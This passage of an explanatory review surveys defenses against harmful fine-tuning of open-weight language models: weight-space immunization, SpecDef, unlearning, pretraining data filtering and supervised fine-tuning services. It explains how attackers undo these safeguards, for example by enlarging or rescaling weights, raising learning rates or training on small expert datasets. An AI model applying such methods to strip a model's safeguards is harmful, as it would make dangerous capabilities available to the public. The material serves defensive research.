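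They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example because a model can't determine whether the subject consented. They added, however, that many developers block all nudes and that this trade-off is worthwhile. This correction weakens their general argument, because it shows that a block can be far too broad and still be worth having if legitimate users lose little by it. A developer therefore has to consider how much useful work a block would prevent, which is far less for nudes than for emails.

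Cullen (2024) makes a similar reply in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The biology example also sets a very high standard, because it requires a model that certainly cannot help with harm. The conditions for a successful defense against harmful fine-tuning require only that harmfulness stay below a level the defender chooses. If there is a narrow set of dangerous laboratory methods, blocking it might meet that requirement while leaving most of biology open.

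### Useful training that weakens safeguards

Harmful and useful training could still be separable if they changed different parts of the model. A developer could then protect the part that harmful training changes and leave the rest open to customization. Research on how refusals break down suggests that this is difficult.

One simple defense limits how far fine-tuning can move the weights from their released values. *Safety Anchor* (2026) tested this limit, measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new weights. Learning harmless tasks normally moved the weights by more than 2 units. Harmful training restored harmful abilities even when the researchers held the distance below 1, because many settings of the weights produce similar behavior, including some within the limit. Tightening the limit would therefore stop useful training before it hindered an attacker.

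Another idea is to remove the few examples in a harmless dataset whose gradients conflict with the model's safety training. Guo and colleagues found that such examples are enough to break refusals, but that models lost their refusals to a comparable degree when trained without them.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how this could happen. They suppose that a safeguard depends on a small number of directions in weight space, along which even slight movement does damage. Harmless training may start out at right angles to all of them. But the slope changes as the weights move, and if the loss surface curves toward the sensitive directions, training accelerates that way. If γ measures the acceleration, the drift after training time t grows at least in proportion to γt². The damage grows with the square of the drift, multiplied by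 the sharpness λ of the sensitive directions, so it is at least proportional to

λγ²t⁴

Doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by 16. Early checks could therefore look reassuring shortly before the safeguard fails.

The result holds only early in training, and only if the surface curves that way. It also assumes that the released model's behavior was already ideal, a simplification that Springer and colleagues say they can relax. The early dip and recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed fits an early effect of this kind, but not damage that keeps growing.

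All of this evidence concerns refusals. It shows that harmless training can have harmful effects, but it doesn't rule out starting weights that would slow harmful training without affecting harmless training.

### An exact answer for a linear model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, study that possibility in a model simple enough to analyze exactly. The developer releases a feature extractor, which is a matrix θ that turns each input into a list of features. A user keeps θ fixed and trains only a classifier w on top of it. If the rows of X are the user's inputs and Y holds the answers the classifier should give, training minimizes

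‖Xθw − Y‖²

The Hessian, a matrix that describes how the loss curves in every direction, is then (apart from a constant factor)

H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

The developer chooses θ, and the user supplies K, which describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction. The condition number κ of H, its largest curvature divided by its smallest, determines how quickly gradient descent is guaranteed to converge.

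In this model, the condition number cannot distinguish between two tasks that use the same inputs, because the answers Y do not appear in H. If one user trains a classifier to recognize expressions in a set of photographs, and another uses the same photographs to classify people by race, both get the same condition number, whatever θ the developer releases.

It can separate tasks whose inputs differ. Write diag(4, 1) for the matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that harmless inputs spread mainly along the first of two directions, so K = diag(4, 1), and harmful inputs mainly along the second, so K = diag(1, 4). Without a feature extractor, each has a condition number of 4. The developer now releases θ = diag(1/2, 1), which halves the first coordinate of every input:

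| Data | K | θᵀKθ | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Harmful | diag(1, 4) | diag(1/4, 4) | 4 | 16 |

The same matrix makes one task better conditioned and the other worse. If both datasets had K = diag(4, 1), this matrix would lower both condition numbers to 1, and any other choice of θ would also give the two datasets equal condition numbers.

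Most real cases would lie somewhere in between. Zheng and colleagues say that if the two datasets' main directions of spread line up perfectly, in order from widest to narrowest, no θ can both maximize the harmful condition number and minimize the harmless one. They do not prove this, and the two condition numbers can still move in opposite directions when the datasets are aligned. For example, K = diag(4, 1) for harmless data and K = diag(2, 1) for harmful data line up perfectly, but releasing θ = diag(1/3, 1) lowers the harmless condition number from 4 to 2.25 and raises the harmful one from 2 to 4.5.

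The gap has a limit that depends only on the data. In every direction, divide the spread of the harmful inputs by the spread of the harmless ones. Let R be the largest of these quotients divided by the smallest. Then for any invertible θ,

κ(harmful) ≤ R × κ(harmless)

This holds because θ reshapes both loss surfaces in the same way, so the quotients stay within the same range. In the first example the quotients are 1/4 and 4, so R is 16, and the chosen θ achieves the whole gap. R is 2 in the aligned example. If the spreads are identical, R is 1 and no gap is possible. So whether harmful and useful training are the same operation is a matter of degree, at least in this model.

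Zheng and colleagues developed a training method that raises the condition number for a harmful task and lowers it for a harmless one. They tested it on 90 pairs of tasks from MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, treating recognition of one digit as harmful and of another as harmless. On average, the harmful condition number rose to 6.3 times its original value, and the harmless one fell to 0.15 times. The harmful number increased relative to the harmless one in all 90 pairs.

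They also tried larger nonlinear networks, with ImageNet (a large collection of labeled photographs) as the harmless task and recognizing car models as the harmful one. In ResNet18, an older image network, the harmful condition number rose 2.4-fold and the harmless one fell by 30%, but ImageNet accuracy dropped from 68.2% to 62.4%. In a vision transformer, which is closer in design to a language model, the harmful condition number rose 7.9-fold and ImageNet accuracy improved by a percentage point.

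In these experiments, the developer always knows about the harmless task and trains for it. Customers bring tasks that the developer has never seen, and Zheng and colleagues' definition of success does not cover those tasks.

### What the convergence bound proves

The link between the condition number and speed comes from a standard result about gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. If w* is the best classifier and wₜ the classifier after t steps, then with a suitable learning rate

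‖wₜ − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w*‖²

The bound falls to 1% of its starting value in one step when κ is 1, about 16 steps when κ is 4, and about 71 when κ is 16. So in the worked example, the developer seems to have made the harmful task more than four times slower to learn.

But the bound is only an upper bound on the remaining distance, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that a slowly falling upper bound does not prove that training is slow. Suppose the harmful classifier in the example differs from the starting point only along the second direction, where the curvature is 4. With a learning rate of 1/4, gradient descent reaches it in one step, even though κ is 16. Harmful training is slow only if some of the necessary change lies along a shallow direction.

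R depends on the most extreme directions, so two datasets that overlap almost everywhere could still have a large R because they differ in one direction. The developer could then create a large gap in condition numbers, but that gap would slow only the part of the harmful task that lies in that direction.

The theory fits large language models even less well, and the formula for R does not apply to them. Fine-tuning usually changes their features as well as the final classifier, so the curvature shifts during training, and the loss surface is not a bowl. Selective slowing probably still needs some systematic difference between harmful and harmless data, and someone who departs from the expected data or training method may still avoid the slow directions. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Zheng and colleagues'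 method and three others, and found that protection weakened substantially when training differed from what the developer had simulated.

### SpecDef: slowing all training

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same theory to language models without trying to be selective. Its method, SpecDef (Spectral Deformation), meets the stability condition almost perfectly but gives up trainability. Both are among the four conditions for a successful defense set out in work also led by Domenic Rosati.

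A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. SpecDef multiplies some of the largest singular values by a huge factor α, then adds a layer that shrinks the result back to its original size. The model's outputs stay the same, but its response to training changes.

For example, a model that doubles its input could store a single weight of 2, or it could store two weights, 1,000 and 0.002, and multiply the input by both. A training step that adds 0.001 to the single weight makes the model multiply by 2.001, while the same step applied to the smaller of the two weights makes it multiply by 3. Training the second version therefore requires much smaller steps to stay stable. With a large enough α, steps small enough to be stable are lost to rounding, and larger ones ruin the model.

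Applying the protection to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds. Even when α was a billion, scores on general tests changed by no more than one percentage point.

#### The comparison with earlier defenses

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defenses by training each defended model on 1,020 biology questions from WMDP and testing it on 255 others. They stopped a run once accuracy passed 60%, the model became twice as bad at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure, or about 510 steps had passed. They repeated this at several learning rates because a defense that works at one rate may fail at another.

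The table gives the average number of steps that some of the models took to pass 60%. RMU and ELM are unlearning methods, and RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal states on harmful text into noise. The filtered model comes from *Deep Ignorance* and has a different base model, which learned nothing at the lower rates. SpecDef, with α set to 10,000, protected a model that had already undergone ELM.

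| Model | Lowest learning rate | 5 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached (46.8%) | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | not reached (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model | – | – | not reached (47.6%) | 126 |
| SpecDef | model broke by step 10 | model broke by step 10 | model broke by step 10 | model broke by step 10 |

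Several defenses looked effective at the lowest rate, but all the earlier ones failed at some higher rate. TAR still took three to seven times as many steps to overcome as the unprotected model needed, but this added only a few dozen steps. Casper and colleagues report the same pattern across the field, with adversarial fine-tuning undoing the best unlearning and safety training within dozens of steps.

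TAR did much better in Tamirisa and colleagues' own tests, and the training data may explain part of the difference. Rosati and colleagues trained on questions in the same format as the test, and even the unprotected model scored only 48.2% before this training. A score above 60% therefore reflects practice at the test as well as recovered knowledge.

SpecDef broke the model at every rate, which the researchers count as a success because an attacker wants a working model. If α is too small, SpecDef can speed up the attack instead, because it enlarges the gradients without making training unstable enough to fail. In a separate test of harmful question answering at the lowest rate, an unprotected Llama took 293 steps to pass 60% harmfulness. With α at 1,000, the protected model took an average of 33 steps, although at least one of the three runs damaged it. With α at a million, every run broke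 the model, and harmfulness stayed below 5%.

Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef prevents training on any data. A hospital training the model on 500 clinic notes would break it, just as an attacker would. They suggest that later versions could target particular data by changing the singular values that matter most for those data, which is close to what Zheng and colleagues do in the linear case. Such a method would again depend on how much harmful and harmless data differ.

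### The cost of undoing SpecDef

Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker can undo this kind of slowing. If the largest singular value in the protected model is M, an attacker who makes the model k times larger can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

without changing the outputs. A model three times the size turns an inflation of a million into 100, and one six times the size turns it into 10. The attacker's cost is therefore linear in the size of the model, but it grows only with the logarithm of α. The defender can make α ten times larger for nothing, and the attacker has to add only a fixed amount to the model in response.

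They tested this on SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, which grew to 876 million when SpecDef protected all its layers. Restoring normal training took about 4 times that many weights when α was 100,000, 6 times when it was a million and 10 times when it was 10 million. Memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step slowed from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, which a single gaming computer could handle.

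The same multiples would matter more for a large model. Making a model of 100 billion weights ten times larger would require hardware for a trillion weights, which few individuals could afford. Rosati and colleagues think such costs deter attackers with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with weapons. They also acknowledge that someone who recognizes the layers SpecDef adds could reverse the change more directly, so an attack could require fewer resources than it did in their test.

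### Slowing as protection against accidents

The theorem assumes that someone is trying to undo the protection. Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish security, where there are attackers, from safety, where there are none, and argue that slowing is still useful for safety. Most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in removing its refusals. If they weaken the refusals anyway, *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for model safeguards, calls this accidental tampering.

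This reply works well for a selective defense. If harmful behavior is slow to learn and the customer's task is not, the customer can finish training before much damage occurs, as in BECON's results in a simulated fine-tuning service. The reply is weak for SpecDef, which prevents accidental tampering only by preventing the useful training that could cause it. A user who still wanted to adapt the model would have to remove the protection deliberately and then train without it.

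### Designs the theorem may not cover

Rosati and colleagues conclude that any method which protects an open-weight model by lengthening harmful training is open to the same attack. They support this partly with a second theorem, which assumes that inputs are bounded and that the parts of the network between the weight matrices do not greatly amplify changes. Under those assumptions, changing the weight matrices is the only way to raise the maximum curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged.

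The rest of the support is less formal. A developer could try to trap training in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss surface that does not lead to a good solution. Rosati and colleagues reply that such traps are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape with noisy training. Moving the starting weights far from a harmful solution has not worked well in earlier research, and pretrained models are usually close to the solutions for many tasks. If the developer flattens the loss surface, the attacker can use a higher learning rate. These arguments from past experience are reasonable, but a new design could prove them wrong.

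BECON relies partly on flattening, and it failed sooner at higher learning rates, as the last argument predicts. The argument applies less clearly to SEAM, because SEAM's trap does not depend only on how long harmful training takes. The theorem gives no reason to think a larger model would remove the trap.

The theorem also addresses only resistance. It shows that an attacker can reverse one kind of slowing, not that whatever slows harmful training must slow useful training equally. The linear model suggests otherwise, since it allows the two kinds of training to slow by different amounts whenever their datasets spread differently. A developer who found a large and consistent difference could build a protection that leaves most customers unaffected, though a determined attacker might still be able to pay to remove it.

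A developer might try to avoid the theorem by leaving out the dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker has to supply it. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that this alone does not guarantee slow learning. They construct a tiny model that contains no information about a task but learns it in one gradient step, because its input already has the right form for the task.

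They then trained the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps. It reached 58.5% on the training questions, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model. In another run, they rescaled some of the filtered model's weights before training. This was quick and didn't change the model's outputs, but after training it reached 69.3%. They conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance against an attacker who can do this.

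The scores on questions outside the training set support a more moderate conclusion. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 45.3% to 54.0%, closing a little over half the gap to the unfiltered model's 60.0%. These scores are averages of three runs that varied by several points, and the training was far shorter than in the original study. Some of the filtered model's slowness evidently came from how its weights were scaled, and some may have come from missing knowledge.

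## The view that dangerous knowledge should be left out from the start

With data filtering, users can fine-tune the model normally on any data, but an attacker has to supply the dangerous knowledge the model never learned. This approach therefore doesn't depend on whether a model can learn harmful material slowly and harmless material at normal speed.

The barrier therefore depends on the topic of the training data as well as the amount. The Basque project could train a filtered model on billions of tokens without teaching it much about how to modify a virus. An attacker who lacks the relevant papers can't compensate by choosing a better learning rate. Filtering doesn't protect against the fraudster who trains on ordinary marketing emails, because no developer would leave such emails out of the original training data.

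Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which makes it the natural stage for this kind of protection. But Rosati, Carbo and colleagues constructed a tiny model showing that a model that lacks information won't necessarily learn it slowly, so only experiments can show how long the protection lasts.

### The filter in Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep models from learning the kind of biology that WMDP tests. They trained each model, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text. In a second phase, called annealing, they trained it on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and more examples of following instructions.

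The researchers used a language model to extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing from about 15,000 of the scientific papers that experts had collected for WMDP. They discarded terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. They then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the web documents contained fewer than two of them and went straight into the training data.

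A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labeled documents, can then score the rest to determine which to remove. The researchers set a low threshold, removing any document that scored about 1% or higher. Running both stages on all the data added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the search flags, which was 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the annealing documents. The weak filter does the same for the web documents but uses the classifier on the annealing documents, where it removed 5.0%. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining text more than once to keep the training total at 550 billion tokens.

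In a test collection where about a third of the documents were hazardous, the text search alone caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

The table shows how the models scored before any attack. Guessing would score 25% on both WMDP tests. The first test leaves out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and in the second, the model rates each choice without seeing the others.

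| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, choices shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

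Filtering removed most of the measurable hazardous knowledge with little effect on anything else. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, but MMLU includes some biology.

### How long the protection lasts

In each 10,000-step attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the WMDP papers in two passes, which took 17 hours on two data-center graphics cards. The filtered models resisted these attacks better than models protected by circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal states when it processes hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text also undid circuit breaking quickly, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

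The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. They don't say how much effort an effective dataset would take.

Rosati and colleagues, by contrast, brought the strongly filtered model above 60% on WMDP in only 126 steps. Their high learning rate helped but can't fully explain the result, because the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used a rate between those two and ran far longer.

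The training data and the target probably matter more. O'Brien and colleagues trained on research papers, while Rosati and colleagues used questions from the test itself. The target of 60% was also higher than the 52.8% the unfiltered model scores on the full test. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a model trained on a thousand of these questions can gain several points by learning patterns unrelated to biology.

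The two results are compatible because the attacks used different training data. The filtered model resisted long fine-tuning on raw scientific text, but fine-tuning on a small set of expert questions and answers quickly raised its test score. In both cases the attacker used material that WMDP's creators had already collected. Neither experiment measured how long it would take to make the model useful for laboratory work.

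### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested filtering individual tokens on models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models of this size are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Whole documents were a poor unit for this filtering because only about 23% of their web documents contained no medical tokens, and only about half the tokens in documents that a classifier labeled medical were themselves medical.

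They therefore filtered individual tokens in two ways. Loss masking lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores, and neither kind of filtering noticeably affected scores in other subjects.

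The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned. The protection looks weaker when measured by how much training it takes to teach the model medicine afterward. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each 1.8-billion-weight model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. The model trained with removal needed 13 times as many tokens as a model protected by the unlearning method RMU, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

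*Deep Ignorance* found that document filtering outperformed other safeguards by more than tenfold. Medicine may be harder to filter by document than the biology of dangerous pathogens, because so many ordinary pages mention medicine. The two studies also used different models and measured recovery differently, so the size of filtering's advantage remains uncertain.

It is also unclear whether the trend Rathi and Radford found will hold in much larger models. They warn that a sufficiently capable model might reverse it by learning a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

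In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made medical knowledge harder to relearn by actively suppressing it during pretraining. They interleaved ordinary training on filtered text with gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss. To match an unfiltered model, a model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as one trained with filtering alone.

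Adding suppression removes part of filtering's appeal, since the model no longer trains normally on everything. A hospital teaching the model medicine would presumably need twenty times the resources, just as an attacker would. The method then has the same problem as TAR and SpecDef, though perhaps only within one field.

### Putting the knowledge in removable weights

A developer who wants both a restricted model and a full one would normally have to pay for additional training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to get both from a single run by confining hazardous knowledge to a small set of weights. Their method, selective gradient masking, divides the weights into a reserved part, θ_forget, and the rest, θ_retain. It treats training text in three ways:

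- When a text carries the label "hazardous", the model uses all its weights to predict it, but only the reserved weights change. The gradient (∇θ_forget, ∇θ_retain) becomes (∇θ_forget, 0).
- For a sample of text that is confidently labeled harmless, the method sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

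After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero to get the restricted model, or leaves them in place to get the full one.

The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labeling mistakes. Once the reserved weights begin to specialize, unlabeled hazardous text also tends to change them more than the other weights. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the hazardous knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on fewer than a million tokens of it.

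They then trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. Restoring that knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. A filter that left out only the biology articles did almost as well, at 85 million tokens. Those articles contained roughly 137 million tokens, so the attacker had to supply well over half as much text as the filter removed.

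In this setup, the full version knew only as much biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. A looser separation raised this figure to 70%, but it also left more biology in the restricted version, equivalent to 12% of the computation, compared with 5% for simple filtering. The developer therefore has to choose between a full version that knows more and a restricted version that knows less. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers present the results as a proof of concept.

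If the developer releases only the restricted weights, a legitimate user who needs the missing subject must either get access to the full version or train the model on that subject, as an attacker would.

### What filtering can't prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of WMDP papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. The researchers note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. That is less reassuring if the model can combine information from many papers.

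Filtering also doesn't suit tendencies such as refusal. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful text, and found them no more consistently resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect this is because scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas insulting someone or agreeing to a bad request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from ordinary text.

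A filtered model may therefore lose its refusals as easily as any other, though it would have less to reveal about the filtered topic. Filtering doesn't necessarily make refusals harder to teach. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in wrong refusals. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

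Developers must also decide what to filter before they train. Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training. A developer who discovers a new hazard after release can't filter it out of the existing model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates filtering among the most durable defenses available, but cautions that researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities.

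Practice may be well behind the research. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered out duplicates, personal data and sexual content, but left filters for individual harms to future work. Filtering by hazard is more established for models of genes and proteins, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

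### Adapting a filtered model to other fields

If filtering only leaves knowledge out, a filtered model should learn unrelated tasks as well as an unfiltered one. In its closest test of this, *Deep Ignorance* fine-tuned both kinds of model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those with blocklisted terms. Both models' scores changed by similar amounts. On LAMBADA, the unfiltered model rose from 51.9% to 61.6% and the weakly filtered one from 54.1% to 61.7%. On MMLU, they fell by 2.1 and 3.2 points, respectively. Scores on hazardous knowledge rose by about two points for each, so the filtered model still scored well below the unfiltered one.

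Rathi and Radford also trained all their largest models on the same 122,000 multiple-choice questions. Afterward, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one in subjects other than medicine and biology.

These results are encouraging, but the training mostly taught the models how to answer questions. None of these studies taught filtered and unfiltered models a new language or an unfamiliar technical field and compared their progress step by step. Testing trainability requires that comparison, so the most important claim in favor of filtering rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

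The claim is least secure for fields close to the filtered one. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing only the biology articles weakened the model in medicine, chemistry and earth science as much as a 7% cut in computation would have. Removing the articles on those subjects as well was equivalent to a 67% cut.

The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes "interferon response" and "bioinformatics", and the strong filter would remove any document that contains both. If Google had filtered Gemma's training data this way, the Gemma model that Yale researchers used to study how drugs and interferon affect tumor cells might have lacked relevant background knowledge.

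## The view that customization should run through a supervised service

A developer that has removed hazardous knowledge from a public model can keep a version with that knowledge on its own servers and let a cancer laboratory customize it through a fine-tuning service. In such a service, the customer uploads data, the provider trains the model, and the customer sends requests to the resulting model without receiving its weights.

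The main argument for a supervised service is that the provider has information that a gradient step can't take into account. The provider knows who sent the data, can test the trained model and can check what the customer does with it. A marketing firm and a fraudster who train on the same persuasive emails will get the same weights, even through a service. But if the fraudster then asks for emails that impersonate a bank, the provider can close the account, without having to make the weights harder to train for one customer than for the other.

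A service also makes partial protections more useful, because the provider decides how many training steps a customer can run. BECON, for example, held up well against ten epochs of purely harmful training but not against twenty. This protection does little against someone who has the weights and can run a hundred epochs, but it might be enough for a provider that allows only ten. The provider can also replace the model if a new attack defeats the protection, whereas a developer who has released the weights can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

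### Supervision from application to withdrawal

Supervision can start before the customer sends any data. Microsoft (2026) requires customers to get approval before they can use reinforcement fine-tuning (training a model by grading its answers) on OpenAI's GPT-5.

Amazon also requires customers to get approval before they can loosen some of its models' safeguards. Amazon Web Services' *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) announced that approved organizations can loosen the Nova models' refusals in the areas of safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. They cannot change the controls that protect children and privacy.

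AWS's *Teaching models to forget* gives the example of a security team that wants a sample phishing email for staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that no model could distinguish this request from a fraudster's. AWS instead judges the customer and gives approved customers a low-rank adapter that makes the model refuse less. The table shows how often Nova 2 Lite refused test prompts with and without an adapter.

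| Test prompts | Refused without adapter | Refused with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 86.5% | 32.8% |
| Security | 91.6% | 45.7% |
| Sensitive content | 79.0% | 33.6% |
| Fairness | 51.8% | 23.8% |
| Red-team prompts | 98.1% | 47% |

Scores for following instructions, mathematics and coding fell by less than two percentage points. The adjusted model refused fewer than half of the red-team prompts, which are normally written to draw out harmful answers, so releasing it openly would be hard to defend. AWS can offer it because AWS chooses who gets the model and still filters the outputs, matching the filters to each customer's approval. AWS also says the model behaves as before in areas the customer has not adjusted, but the published results include no separate measurement of this.

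Providers next screen the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the newest model its customers could train, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. The training job fails if any of these exceeds a severity threshold that customers can't change. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running and training models from several companies, also has automated tests that can stop a job if its data appear to conflict with Anthropic's license terms, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues*.

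The provider also decides which training settings to offer. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists the number of epochs and the batch size among the settings customers can choose. In Rosati and colleagues' comparison, every earlier defense for open weights failed at some higher learning rate. A provider can cap the learning rate, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

Amazon gives customers much more freedom in Nova Forge. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) introduced the service as a way to start from early, unfinished versions of Nova. Customers can update all the weights or only an adapter, and can write their own training loop. This makes large projects possible but leaves more problems for later checks to catch.

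After training, the provider tests the model. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories of harm, including hate, instructions for illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in any category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft simulated a conversation with the new model and checked for the same four categories of harm as in its data screening.

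Testing the fine-tuned model can reveal damage that would be hard to predict from the data. In the experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples, the fewest OpenAI accepts, overrode much of the model's safety training. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, stresses in a policy brief that the model became more willing to answer many kinds of harmful request that it had never trained on. Damage that broad should be easier to find by testing the model than by reading ten examples.

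Monitoring continues after the customer starts using the model. For customized Nova models, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that check requests and answers for harmful content and for repeated violations. If they detect a possible violation, AWS may ask the customer for an explanation, which is one way to learn a purpose that isn't clear from the text. AWS may suspend a customer who doesn't respond or comply.

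In practice, providers often choose to look at less than the main argument assumes. AWS's monitoring is fully automatic, with no employee reading the requests or answers. The service doesn't store them either, so AWS has to look for patterns in the classifiers' scores. Microsoft tested models but kept only the verdict on whether each could be deployed. Thinking Machines Lab, whose Tinker service trains open models, may monitor customers under its *Service Terms of Use* (2026) but doesn't commit to doing so. These limits help protect customers' secrets, but they make misuse harder to recognize.

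Research from 2025, including *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), finds that checks on individual training examples can't catch every harmful job. Providers respond by layering their checks, so that a job that passes the data screening still faces a model test and later monitoring. Suppose that check i misses a fraction mᵢ of harmful jobs and wrongly stops a fraction fᵢ of harmless ones. If three checks make their mistakes independently, then together they

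miss m₁m₂m₃ of the harmful jobs, and wrongly stop 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃) of the harmless ones.

Suppose three checks each miss 20% of attackers and wrongly stop 2% of legitimate customers. If their errors were independent, using all three would cut the share of attackers missed to 0.8%, but each added check would stop more legitimate customers, bringing the total to 5.9%. Real checks will catch fewer attackers than this, because data that mislead one check may mislead the next.

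### Repairing safeguards during and after training

Many customers who weaken a model's refusals don't intend to, and a provider can build a repair into their training. The simplest repair mixes in safety data, usually harmful requests paired with refusals. Training then minimizes

L_customer(θ) + λ L_safety(θ)

where L_customer is the loss on the customer's data, L_safety is the loss on the safety data, and λ sets how much weight safety gets. Each step is a compromise between the two gradients, so the repair slows the customer's task wherever they conflict. Someone with the weights can set λ to zero, but a customer of the service can't.

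A small amount of safety data may not be enough to keep a model safe. The 500 safety examples that Qi and colleagues mixed into a harmless dataset prevented less than half of the damage to GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety. Lisa, a method that alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety data, had a larger effect in Nguyen and colleagues' simulated service. On school mathematics, it cut the harmful score by three quarters but also reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth, a serious loss for a customer building a mathematics tutor. On film reviews and news articles, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

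Amazon sells a related kind of mixing through Nova Forge, which lets customers blend their own data with data that Amazon has curated for Nova. If models lose refusals the same way they forget other skills, continuing to train on Amazon's data should help preserve them, provided that the data include refusals. The extra examples take computing time that could have gone to the customer's task.

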